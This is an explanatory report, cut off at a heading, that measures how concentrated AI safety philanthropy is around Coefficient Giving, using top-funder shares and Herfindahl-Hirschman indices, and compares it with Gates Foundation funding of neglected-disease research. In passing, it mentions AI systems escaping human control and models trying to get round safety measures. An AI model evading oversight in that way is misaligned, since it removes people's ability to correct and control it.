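# Donor concentration in AI safety compared with other fields that depend on philanthropy

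## What donor concentration means and how it is measured

AI safety is work to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, from its use in designing biological weapons to systems that escape human control. It includes technical research, policy analysis and the training of new specialists. Outside the AI companies, philanthropists pay for much of this work. The largest grantmaker by far is Coefficient Giving, an American organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

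Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes grants for Cybench, a set of tests from Stanford University that measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks; Redwood Research, which designs safety measures meant to work even if a model tries to get round them; and MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Governments and companies also pay for some of this kind of work. The British government's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of more than £27 million for alignment research (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, among the fund's backers, along with foundations.

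Donor concentration is the degree to which a field's money comes from few sources. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, were "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", and that other funders could correct its blind spots. For example, it said it had been slow to see that advances in AI were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and that a smaller fund was already paying for such research before Coefficient scaled up. It also wrote that the source of a policy group's money affects how the group is received, so right-of-centre groups benefit from right-of-centre donors, and some conservative groups may not suit Good Ventures at all. Coefficient was appealing for more donors, so it had a reason to stress the need for them, but it had less reason to invent its own mistakes.

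Lewars (2026), an outsider, puts it more strongly in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*. He argues that one programme officer's decision can determine whether a grantee survives, and recalls strategy meetings at which organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. He also worries about a single point of failure, citing the collapse of the FTX Foundation, the charity attached to a failed cryptocurrency exchange. Lewars runs an advisory service for donors and declares the conflict of interest. He also gives arguments against his own view: new grantmakers will be less experienced, several funders have to spend effort on coordinating, and a harmful project is more likely to find a willing backer when more funders can act alone. High concentration may therefore do harm or good, and the first step is to measure it.

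### Donors and grantmakers

A donor is the person or foundation that provides the money. A grantmaker is the organisation that decides where the money goes, whether or not the money is its own. Many large foundations are both, since they hold an endowment and employ the staff who spend it. In AI safety, the donor and the grantmaker are often separate.

Not all of the money Coefficient Giving directs comes from Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that it had stayed a separate organisation so that it could one day advise other donors. In 2024 it directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* gives a figure of over $200 million for 2025. These totals cover all its causes, from lead poisoning to farm animals, so they don't show how much of its AI safety money comes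 from other donors.

The same donor can also fund several grantmakers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds in which outside recommenders advise wealthy donors. Until 2026, its main rounds had one such donor, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Moskovitz joined him that year. By Manifund's figures, Tallinn is paying $34.10 million of the 2026 main round and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Ranking grantmakers rather than donors would count the whole $63 million as independent of Coefficient, even though 46% of it comes from Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Coefficient.

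Which ranking to use depends on the risk being assessed. Counting grantmakers is appropriate if the risk is that one team's poor judgement will leave good projects without money, because the fund's recommenders reach their own conclusions. For the risk that a fortune shrinks or a donor loses interest, it is better to count donors, and the fund offers less protection against that risk than its separate name suggests.

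Grantmakers also fund one another, so an analyst can easily count the same dollars twice. In 2025 Coefficient awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation. BlueDot has since become a grantmaker too, and by November 2026 it had given away about $9 million. A total that includes both organisations' grants may therefore count some of that money twice. Manifund warns of double counting in its own table of funders, though it judges the amounts too small to change the overall picture.

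Research on neglected diseases has a settled rule for counting money that passes through intermediaries, as much of its funding does. Policy Cures Research, now called Impact Global Health, runs the field's annual spending survey, G-FINDER. Its *Funding flows* separates "inward" funding, which goes from a funder to an intermediary, from "onward" funding, which goes from the intermediary to the people who develop a drug or vaccine. The survey's standard totals include inward funding and exclude onward funding, and an alternative setting does the reverse, so no total includes both. Inward funding better shows who supplies a field, which makes it the better basis for measuring donor concentration. Totals that use onward funding are better for seeing who finally receives the money, but they understate the amount because some intermediaries report little or nothing about what they pass on.

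### Three measures

Suppose that a field has four funders, who between them give 100 in a year. The unit doesn't matter.

| Funder | Giving | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70% | 4,900 |
| B | 15 | 15% | 225 |
| C | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| D | 5 | 5% | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 100% | 5,250 |

The simplest measure is the top-funder share, which is the largest funder's giving divided by all the giving counted in the field that year. Here it is 70%. It needs only two numbers, but it doesn't show how the other 30% is split among the remaining funders.

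The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, uses every funder's share. Economists devised it to study industries, and American competition authorities use it to screen company mergers. It is the sum of the squares of the percentage shares, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. The index approaches zero in a market of many small firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. The Department's example is a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%, which has an HHI of 2,600. The invented field also has four funders, but its HHI is 5,250, about twice as high, because one funder is much larger than the rest.

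The third measure, the effective number of funders, is easier to picture than an HHI of 5,250. It is 10,000 divided by the HHI. If a field has *n* funders of equal size, each holds 100/*n* per cent, and the squares of those shares add up to 10,000/*n*. Dividing 10,000 by that sum gives *n*. Rosenbluth pointed out in *Measures of Concentration*, an early survey of the subject, that when firms are of equal size, the index is the reciprocal of their number. The invented field has four funders, but its effective number is about 1.9, so it is about as concentrated as a field with two equal funders.

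Squaring the shares gives the largest funder much more weight than the others. Funder A accounts for 4,900 of the 5,250 points. If fifty small funders, each giving 0.1 percent of the total, replaced funder D, the HHI would fall only to about 5,226. The HHI is therefore useful even though nobody can list every small donor to a field. For the same reason, a long list of funders is poor evidence of diversity. Manifund's database of AI safety grants covers more than 800 funders, but a field with that many funders could have almost any degree of concentration.

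*Measurement of market (industry) concentration based on value validity* (Kvålseth, 2022) shows that the HHI reacts too strongly at high values and too weakly at low ones, using the shares 70, 15, 10 and 5 as an example. Moving five percentage points from the smallest of these shares to the largest raises the HHI by 700 points, from 5,250 to 5,950. The same move in the Justice Department's more even market adds only 150. A gap of several hundred points between two highly concentrated fields may therefore reflect only a modest difference in their funders' shares. The effective number of funders changes more consistently in these two cases, falling by about 0.2 in both.

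None of the three measures captures what a grantee could fall back on if its main funder left. Suppose the largest funder gives 70% of the money in each of two fields. In the first, a single rival gives the other 30%, and in the second, thirty small funders give 1% each. The HHI is 5,800 in the first field and 4,930 in the second, so the first is more concentrated by that index. Lewars proposes a different test of over-concentration, which is whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one stopped funding it. A rival with 30% could do that for a good many grantees, but a funder with 1% could do it for very few, so the second field is more concentrated by this test. This is a reason to look at the size of the second-largest funder as well.

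Double counting also affects these measures. If funder D is an intermediary and all of its 5 came from funder A, only 95 of new money has entered the field. Counting inward funding, A has given 70 of the 95, or 74%, and there are 1.7 effective funders. Counting onward funding, A has given 65 directly and D has given 5, so A's share is 68% and there are 2.0 effective funders. Counting the 5 twice puts A's share at 70%, a small error because the intermediary is small.

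### What goes into the total

A share depends on the total it is divided by, and the choice of total can matter more than anything above. *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (Snyder, 2024) gives the example of Jeff Bezos, who told Congress in 2020 that Amazon accounted for less than 1% of a $25 trillion global market, which included all retail. Amazon's share looks very different if the market is defined as online shopping in one country.

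In a field that depends on grants, a donor's share can be measured against either of two totals. The philanthropic total is all the money that foundations and individuals give to the field. The all-sector total adds what governments and companies spend on it. The choice of total can change which field appears more dependent on its largest foundation, as in two more invented fields. In the first, philanthropists give 100, including 70 from the largest foundation, while governments spend 300 and companies spend 100. In the second, philanthropists also give 100, including 50 from the largest foundation, but governments and companies together add only 25. The largest foundation supplies 70% of philanthropic money in the first field and 50% in the second, but it supplies 14% of all money in the first and 40% in the second.

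The top funder can also change. If one government ministry spends 200 in the first field, the all-sector top-funder share there is 40%, the same as in the second field, but the top funder is the ministry. Anyone comparing the fields has to specify whether they mean the largest funder of any kind or the largest foundation.

Which total is more suitable depends on the purpose. The all-sector total is relevant to a university scientist who can apply to a ministry if a foundation rejects their proposal. A campaign group that criticises the ministry probably can't take its money, so the philanthropic total is closer to the funding available to that group.

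Measuring donor concentration also requires separating philanthropic money from public and corporate money. *Private Philanthropy for Development*, a survey of large foundations by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, classifies money by its source. It counts what foundations spend from endowments, legacies, investments and donations, and excludes activities financed only by the public sector. The donations it counts include those from companies, which a strict philanthropic total would exclude. Some AI safety funding is also hard to classify. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit whose wealth is a large stake in an AI company, and Manifund includes it in its main table of funders. Manifund leaves out the chipmaker NVIDIA's pledge of computing time worth $250 million to safety and security research in Britain. Another analyst could reasonably decide either case differently.

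### Why a share needs a comparison

Even once the total is settled, judging whether a top-funder share of 70% is unusual requires a comparison with similar fields. If the leading foundation in each of a dozen such fields gives between 60% and 80%, then 70% is ordinary, but it would need explaining if they give between 15% and 30%. Some concentration is unavoidable when a field has few funders, as young or unpopular causes may because few people have taken them up. With three funders, the largest must give at least a third of the money, and the HHI can't fall below 3,333. The Justice Department publishes cut-offs for a "highly concentrated" market, but it wrote them for companies that compete to sell things, and donors don't compete in that sense.

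The first step is therefore to measure the largest funder's share of AI safety giving, counting donors and grantmakers separately. The second is to find the same figures for other fields, including neglected-disease research and nuclear security, where one foundation has also provided much of the money. The third is to put the figures on the same basis so they can be compared, since they come from surveys with different rules. The fourth, which depends on the first three, is to choose a standard for "unusually concentrated" and apply it. The last is to look at what happened in fields where one funder dominated, because a field can be unusually concentrated without being worse off.

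## Measuring the largest funder's share of AI safety philanthropy

The most useful source here is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which is compiled and regularly updated by Manifund, a website where donors choose among public project proposals. The version of 1 November 2026 covers thirteen grantmakers. It lists what each expects to give to AI safety in 2026 and, for most of them, what they gave in 2025. If a grantmaker funds several causes, Manifund tries to count only its AI safety giving. Manifund calls the table a rough summary and many of the figures best guesses, but it explains in notes where the figures come from, so a reader can replace a doubtful one and see how much the largest funder's share changes.

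The table leaves out government funding and nearly all company spending, so the shares below are of the philanthropic total. They rank grantmakers rather than donors. Ranking donors takes extra steps, which come after the 2026 figures.

### The 2025 calculation

Eight of the thirteen grantmakers have a figure above zero for 2025. Besides Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), they are Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs some funds of its own; Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit; the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools money from several donors for urgent projects; Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt; the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants, many to individuals, until it closed in August 2026; and Manifund, which compiled the list and includes itself because it also distributes money.

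| Grantmaker | 2025 giving ($m) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 5,218 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 112 |
| SFF | 35 | 6.2% | 38 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 28 |
| AISTOF | about 15 | 2.6% | 7 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 3 |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 1 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Total | 566.2 | 100% | 5,408 |

The eight figures total $566.2 million, and Coefficient's $409 million is 72.2% of that. The squared shares add up to an HHI of about 5,408 (the rounded squares in the table come to one point less). Dividing 10,000 by 5,408 gives an effective number of 1.85 funders, so the field was a little more concentrated than one with two equal funders.

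Coefficient alone accounts for 5,218 of the 5,408 points, so it hardly matters to the index whether AISTOF gave $15 million or $10 million.

Longview, the second-largest grantmaker, moved about a seventh as much as Coefficient. Coefficient made a $36 million grant to Redwood Research in November 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). That grant was larger than SFF's giving for the whole year and more than half of Longview's. If Coefficient had withdrawn, none of the other funders could have taken over many commitments of that size.

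Among the five of the eight grantmakers for which Manifund gives a 2025 count of grants or funded projects, Coefficient made 45% of the grants but supplied 89% of the money. It made 232 of the 511 grants, compared with 144 for Manifund, 88 for SFF, 27 for Schmidt Sciences and 20 for the Long-Term Future Fund. Its average grant was about $1.8 million, against roughly $390,000 at SFF and $41,000 at Manifund. Someone who needs $40,000 for a research project has more places to ask than you would expect from the 72% figure, and an organisation that needs $10 million a year has fewer.

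### How far the 2025 figure could move

Coefficient's row matters most and is the sum of two public lists of grants. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund has 189 grants for 2025, worth $324.3 million. The GCR Opportunities Fund has 43, worth $85.0 million. GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, a category that also includes pandemics and nuclear war, so some of those 43 grants may have little to do with AI. Excluding the GCR fund leaves Coefficient with $324.3 million of the field's $481.5 million, which lowers its share to 67.4% and the HHI to about 4,800.

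The lists also change after the year ends, because Coefficient adds grants late and seems to re-date or reclassify others. In September 2026, Manifund saw the GCR fund's 2025 total fall from $97.0 million to $85.0 million within two weeks. A correction of that size changes Coefficient's share by only 0.6 percentage points.

A more serious problem is that the lists are incomplete. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) at $351 million. That is $27 million more than the Navigating Transformative AI list, even though the description of the $351 million doesn't mention AI policy, which Coefficient also funds. With $351 million in place of $409 million, Coefficient's share is 69.1%. If the $351 million doesn't overlap with the GCR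 fund's $85.0 million, Coefficient gave $436 million and its share is 73.5%. Some overlap is likely, since training programmes could come under either heading, so $436 million is a high estimate.

Manifund names three large grants missing from the public database: $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million to Redwood Research over two years; and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. All three became public in 2026 and affect that year's share.

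The other rows are uncertain too, especially Longview's. Longview Philanthropy (2025) reported that it had directed over $50 million that year to reducing catastrophic and existential risks. A staff member later gave a figure of over $60 million, which Manifund uses. A job posting in August 2026 gave a figure of over $75 million, which covers all of Longview's giving. Coefficient's share is 73.5% with the lowest of these figures and 70.4% with the highest.

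Some giving is missing from the 2025 column. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, made eight grants in 2025 worth $7.08 million. The Astralis Foundation, a British non-profit that pools money from more than a dozen donors, gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, but Manifund has no figure for 2025 alone. AI companies and foundations also set up a fund of more than $10 million in late 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists its backers as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and two American foundations. Part of that money is corporate, and part may already be in the table under Schmidt Sciences. Adding all three amounts in full to the 2025 total lowers Coefficient's share to 66.7%, though this overstates the missing giving because two of the amounts cover more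 than one year.

| Change to the 2025 table | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|
| No change | 72.2% |
| Navigating Transformative AI Fund only ($324.3m) | 67.4% |
| Coefficient's own figure ($351m) | 69.1% |
| Coefficient's own figure plus the GCR fund ($436m) | 73.5% |
| Longview at $50m | 73.5% |
| Longview at $75m | 70.4% |
| Three missing funders added in full ($47.1m) | 66.7% |
| All the changes that lower the share, with Coefficient at $324.3m | 59.7% |
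| All the changes that raise the share, with Coefficient at $436m | 74.8% |

The last two rows combine the assumptions that give Coefficient the lowest and highest shares, so its true share is probably well within that range. Most changes to a single assumption leave the share between 67% and 74%.

Coefficient's share depends on how the field is defined. Some foundations pay for work on AI's effects on society that Manifund doesn't count as AI safety. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes awards such as $500,000 to TechEquity, to hold the technology industry accountable for spreading prosperity, and $3 million for a project on how communities can have a say in the use of AI. Adding $18 million to the 2025 total would put Coefficient's share at 70.0%. Counting all philanthropy concerned with AI could lower it much further, but that would describe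 a different field, and many of the grantees would not see themselves as working on the same problem.

Unlisted donors are harder to account for, but it is possible to calculate how much they would have to give to lower Coefficient's share. If Coefficient gave *C* out of a known total *T*, unlisted giving of *C*/*s* − *T* would reduce its share to *s*. Reducing it to one half would take 409/0.5 − 566.2, or about $252 million. Reducing it to 45% would take about $343 million, more than twice what the other seven grantmakers gave together. Two anonymous donors appeared on the first list of backers for Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme, but for about $3 million and $2 million. Hiding $343 million would have required the equivalent of nine or ten grants the size of Redwood's, with no grantee, adviser or tax filing revealing them. A few tens of millions of dollars could easily have escaped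 notice, but would lower Coefficient's share by only a few points.

### Expected giving in 2026

The same calculation for 2026 gives a lower share. The last column shows where each figure comes from, according to Manifund's notes.

| Grantmaker | Expected 2026 giving ($m) | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 54.0% | Plan for the year |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 13.5% | Manifund's estimate |
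| Longview Philanthropy | 200 | 10.8% | Target no longer on its website |
| Macroscopic | 100 | 5.4% | Upper limit for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | 100 | 5.4% | Plan in a job posting |
| SFF | 64 | 3.5% | Recommendations of the main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 45 | 2.4% | Forecast for its first round |
| AISTOF | 40 | 2.2% | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | 20 | 1.1% | Manifund's estimate |
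| BlueDot Impact | 11 | 0.6% | Ten months, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | about 10 | 0.5% | One year of a €50m pledge |
| Manifund | 8 | 0.4% | Ten months, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund | 4 | 0.2% | Money left by the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Total | 1,852 | 100% | |

Coefficient's $1 billion is 54.0% of the $1,852 million total. The squared shares add up to an HHI of about 3,297. On these figures, the effective number of funders (the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same HHI) would rise from 1.85 in 2025 to 3.0 a year later.

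The evidence for such a large change is weak, because most of the column consists of plans, targets and estimates, and plans in this field have been poor guides to actual giving. SFF expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its 2026 main round, then recommended $63 million. Longview said in its hiring materials that it aimed to move $200 million in 2026, which would make it the second-largest funder in the field. It has since taken that page down, and now says only that it expects 2026 to be substantially bigger than 2025. The OpenAI Foundation said in June it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, a programme that also covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of those grants. If Longview's total were $75 million and the OpenAI Foundation's were $130 million, Coefficient's share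 would be 62%.

Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding alone. It reported biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year. Manifund's profile describes the $1 billion as an allocation to catastrophic risks in general, which would include biosecurity and so overstate the AI part, but Coefficient's breakdown means the figure is more likely to be too low for AI safety than too high. The $1 billion is a total of commitments, and some of the grants will pay out over several years. Commitments are also uneven over time. Coefficient made $352 million of them in August 2026, about as much as in the whole of 2025.

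Much of the fall in Coefficient's share from 72% to 54% comes from grantmakers that have no figures in the 2025 column. If the table kept only the eight grantmakers with 2025 figures, counting the Transformative AI Fund as the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, the expected total for 2026 would be $1,436 million and Coefficient's share would be 69.6%. Adding the OpenAI Foundation lowers the share to 59.3%, and adding the remaining four grantmakers lowers it to 54.0%. The OpenAI Foundation, which has yet to publish its grants, therefore accounts for two-thirds of the difference between 69.6% and 54.0%. Astralis accounts for part of the rest, but it was already raising money before 2026, so some of the apparent fall in concentration is just better coverage.

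For these reasons, the 2025 figure is better for comparisons with other fields. The 2026 figure suggests that concentration is falling, but nobody will know by how much until the grantmakers publish what they gave.

### Counting donors instead of grantmakers

So far, all of Coefficient's $409 million has been counted as if it came from one source. The largest donor's share depends on how much of that money came from Good Ventures, a figure Coefficient doesn't publish for AI safety. Across all causes, other donors provided over $200 million of Coefficient's more than $1 billion in 2025. If the mix was the same for AI safety, Good Ventures gave about four-fifths of the $409 million, or about $327 million, which is 58% of the field's total.

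If no outside money went to AI safety, Good Ventures' share was the full 72%. If outside donors gave $200 million and all of it went to AI safety, Good Ventures' share was 37%, but that would leave none of their money for global health, animal welfare or other causes. Coefficient Giving said in October 2025 that it was advising more than twenty individual donors who were giving significant amounts to AI safety, so the outside share was probably not zero. A reasonable central guess for Good Ventures' share is about 58%, though this is much less certain than the grantmaker's share.

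SFF's row is simpler for 2025 because Tallinn was still its only funder, so the grantmaker's share and the donor's share are the same. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) puts the round's expected payout at $34.92 million, which gives a share of about 6%. Longview and AISTOF both pool or direct money from several donors, so one of those donors may have given more than Tallinn without appearing in any table.

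The two rankings diverge in 2026 because Moskovitz is paying $29.03 million of SFF's main round, alongside Tallinn's $34.10 million. The table above counts both amounts in SFF's row. Moving Moskovitz's part to Coefficient's row, so that money from one fortune is counted together, raises the top share from 54.0% to 55.6% and the HHI from 3,297 to about 3,460. The 55.6% figure overstates Moskovitz and Tuna's own share, because it still treats all of Coefficient's own money as coming from them.

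Moving the $29.03 million corrects the attribution without changing the total. But if Moskovitz had paid his part through Coefficient, and Coefficient's $1 billion already included it, the $29.03 million would be counted twice. The right correction would then be to subtract it from both SFF's row and the total, which would fall to $1,823 million. Coefficient's share would be 54.9%. An analyst who can't tell which case applies can still put the share between 54.0% and 55.6%.

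The 2026 table seems to count about $2 million twice. The Long-Term Future Fund closed with about $3.7 million left. It is spending roughly $2.8 million of that on existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and passing the rest to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. According to Manifund, the successor's $4 million row is based on the whole balance, while Lightcone's $45 million row includes about $2 million from the closing fund. The overlap is about 0.1% of the table's total, which supports Manifund's view that such overlaps don't change the broad picture. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also on the first list of Lightcone's backers, for about $5 million and $10 million, so the attribution problem arises for Lightcone too.

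### Trace and other checks

Manifund also runs Trace, a database of individual grants that would in principle allow a more detailed calculation. *Announcing Trace*, the launch post of August 2026, gives its size as $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, in over 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. By November the database had grown to $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants. That growth will include both new giving and old grants that the compilers had not yet found.

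Trace draws on grant lists from Coefficient, SFF and other funders, American tax filings, and recipients' disclosures. According to Manifund, AI does most of the labelling of grants by cause, and the labels may be wrong. Where funders don't report their grants, the compilers enter a best guess for the fund as a whole, marked as an estimate. In the extreme case of AISTOF, individual grants make up only 9% of the $47 million in total giving that Trace lists. Trace's figure for AISTOF's giving in 2026 is $25 million, while the bulletin's forecast, based on private communications, is $40 million.

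To calculate the top funder's share from Trace, an analyst would first have to pick a single year, because a two-decade total mixes periods with different leading funders. The analyst would then have to remove the many animal welfare grants that came in with Coefficient's list, grants from the British government's AI Security Institute, and grants from one funder to another. The result would still be a weak check on the bulletin, since the same organisation compiled both, partly from the same lists and guesses. Trace would be more useful for finding out how much particular grantees depend on Coefficient.

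A comparison with climate philanthropy gives a better check on the total. Coefficient Giving wrote in 2025 that philanthropy to limit climate risk came to about $9–15 billion in 2023, and estimated that this was about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety. The bulletin's total of $566 million falls inside that range, but it is for 2025. A total for 2024 should be a good deal lower, because Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding more than doubled, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025.

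Adding up the known giving for 2024 confirms this. Longview directed $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total, so it directed less than $30 million in 2024. SFF's chart of its annual giving shows $41 million for 2024, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million. With Coefficient's $168 million, the total is at most about $245 million, and Coefficient supplied 69% of it. SFF's figure is somewhat uncertain, because the 2024 rounds in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to only $24 million. Grants the fund made outside its application rounds that year may explain the gap. With the lower figure, Coefficient's share would be 74%. Macroscopic, AISTOF and others also gave money in 2024, so the true share on this basis was somewhat lower, but they would have had to give about $205 million for the total to reach even $450 million.

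If philanthropists gave $450–750 million in 2024, Coefficient's $168 million was only 22–37% of the total. That is hard to reconcile with Coefficient's description of itself and Good Ventures as a concentrated share of the field. One explanation is that the $168 million leaves out some of Coefficient's AI work, such as policy grants. Coefficient would have needed another $57 million in uncounted grants to supply half of $450 million, which is quite possible. To supply half of $750 million, it would have needed another $207 million, more than the $168 million itself. The climate remark is therefore compatible with Coefficient being dominant only if the total was near the bottom of the range. The remark was a rough comparison in an appeal for donors, and it confirms only that the field's total was in the hundreds of millions.

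An outside estimate from the same period is closer to the bulletin's result. Todd, who had served as a recommender for SFF, wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (December 2024) that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures. He also guessed that groups Good Ventures wouldn't fund could reach only about 25% of the philanthropic money available, which would put its share nearer to three-quarters. These are one informed person's impressions, and they describe a smaller field than that of 2025. They also concern Good Ventures as the donor, so they can be compared with the rough 58% above as well as with Coefficient's 72%. Todd added that Good Ventures often provided 80% of the funding of an organisation it supported.

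## Neglected-disease research: the G-FINDER survey and the Gates Foundation

The figure of 72% for AI safety in 2025 is based on a table that its compilers call a rough summary. The figures for neglected-disease research are much more reliable because they come from G-FINDER, an annual funding survey with data going back to 2007. In 2023 the Gates Foundation supplied 83% of philanthropic funding for this research and about 19% of funding from all sectors. The foundation gives out its own money through its own staff, so there is no need to rank donors and grantmakers separately.

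Neglected diseases are mostly infections, such as malaria and tuberculosis, whose patients are too poor to make a new drug profitable. *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* (Anderson, 2026) gives the example of sleeping sickness. In the late 1990s, doctors still treated it with an arsenic-based drug that killed roughly one patient in 20. The maker of a less dangerous drug had stopped producing it in 1995 because it was unprofitable. The newest treatment, a single dose of tablets registered in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in June 2026, came from the drug company Sanofi and a non-profit that depends on grants.

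### What the survey covers

Impact Global Health, which runs G-FINDER, includes a disease in the survey only if it disproportionately affects people in poorer countries, new products are needed against it, and the market is too weak for companies to develop those products unaided. The survey covers 23 diseases and groups of diseases, from HIV to snakebite, according to Our World in Data's *Funding for technology* (2026). HIV, tuberculosis and malaria receive about two-thirds of the funding.

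The filter applies to products as well as diseases, according to *Smart Decisions* (2025), Impact Global Health's report on 2023 funding. For example, research on dengue drugs counts, but research on dengue vaccines does not. *Introduction to the G-FINDER project*, which the organisation wrote under its earlier name, Policy Cures Research, says such research is excluded because companies probably have commercial motives for it, or are designing products for rich countries. For leptospirosis, a bacterial infection, only research on diagnostic tests counts.

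Within those limits, the survey covers everything from basic research to studies of products already on the market. It leaves out the delivery of treatments, advocacy, routine disease surveillance, community education and general capacity building, as well as research on health systems and on how best to use existing tools. The shares below therefore describe who pays to invent and test new products, which may be quite different from who pays to get them to patients.

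The survey's scope affects funders' shares as well as the totals. Including dengue vaccines would probably add a lot of company funding, which would lower the Gates Foundation's share of all funding but barely change its share of philanthropic funding. Including health-systems research could change both shares.

Impact Global Health reports on women's health and emerging infections such as Ebola separately from neglected diseases. PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* puts total funding for global health research at $14.3 billion in 2021 and just over $8 billion in 2024. Most of that fall came from the end of emergency COVID-19 spending, so the top funder's share of this wider total would reflect the pandemic as well as any change in who funds neglected-disease research.

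### How the team collects and checks the figures

The survey goes to more than 900 organisations in about 60 countries, including funders, the intermediaries that pass money on, and the companies and laboratories that develop products. According to *G-FINDER*, Policy Cures Research's account of the survey's method, each organisation enters its grants one at a time, giving the amount, the disease, the type of product, the stage of research and the name of the funder or recipient. For some public bodies with very large datasets, most importantly the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the team takes the grant data from public databases instead.

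The team then checks every grant against the rules on scope. Software compares the payments that funders and recipients report, and the team contacts both when the figures differ. This may reveal grants that a funder forgot or exaggerated.

The G-FINDER survey counts only disbursements, the money a funder paid out during its financial year, so a five-year grant appears in instalments. The Coefficient Giving figures for AI safety are mostly commitments, which are counted all at once.

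Companies fund their own research, so instead of grants they report the number of staff working on these diseases, their salaries and direct project costs. They must leave out gifts in kind and the cost of capital. The G-FINDER team compares each company's costs with those of other companies and queries any that look unusual. To protect confidentiality, it publishes only pooled totals, one for multinational companies and one for small firms, so readers can't see what any one company spent.

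Comparing one year with another requires two corrections, the first of which is for inflation. In nominal dollars, funding rose by a little under 4% in 2023, but after Impact Global Health's adjustment for inflation, it fell by $29 million, or less than 1%. Inflation doesn't affect shares of 2023 funding, because every amount is in 2023 dollars.

The second correction accounts for changes in who answers the survey. If a company joins, the total rises even though nobody has spent more. The team therefore also publishes "participation-adjusted" changes, which compare only the organisations that took part in both years. On that basis, total funding fell by $70 million rather than $29 million. Small companies' reported spending rose by 22% to $78 million, but firms that had answered before accounted for only $28 million of it, and their spending had dropped by nearly half.

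### Who paid in 2023

The total for 2023 was $4,170 million. G-FINDER data now extend to 2024, but the breakdown here is for 2023.

| Source | 2023 funding ($m) | Share of all money | Share of philanthropic money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and public bodies | 2,622 | 62.9% | |
| *of which NIH* | 1,827 | 43.8% | |
| Philanthropists | 929 | 22.3% | 100% |
| *of which Gates Foundation* | 775 | 18.6% | 83.4% |
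| *of which Wellcome* | about 109 | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| *of which all others* | about 45 | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Companies | 619 | 14.8% | |
| Total | 4,170 | 100% | |

The Gates Foundation's two shares come from dividing $775 million by $929 million and by $4,170 million. Wellcome, a British foundation, has been the second-largest philanthropic funder in every year of the survey. Its figure in the table is calculated from Impact Global Health's statement that Wellcome's funding fell by $4.9 million, or 4.3%. That implies about $114 million in 2022 and $109 million in 2023, give or take two or three million.

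Across all sectors combined, NIH was the largest funder and gave more than twice as much as the Gates Foundation. It also supplied 70% of all public money, so government funding for these diseases depends on one source nearly as much as AI safety philanthropy does.

A third total, which might be more useful to a scientist looking for a grant, is the $3,176 million that went to outside recipients. The rest of the $4,170 million, about a quarter, stayed within the organisation that provided it, because companies pay for their own research and governments run their own laboratories. The Gates Foundation's $775 million is 24% of the outside funding. NIH spent roughly $250 million in-house, and the rest of its money makes up about half of the outside funding. Applicants have less choice than these shares suggest, because not all of this money is open to competition. Most of the foundation's recent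 increase in tuberculosis vaccine funding, for example, went to the Gates Medical Research Institute, which is testing a vaccine called M72.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

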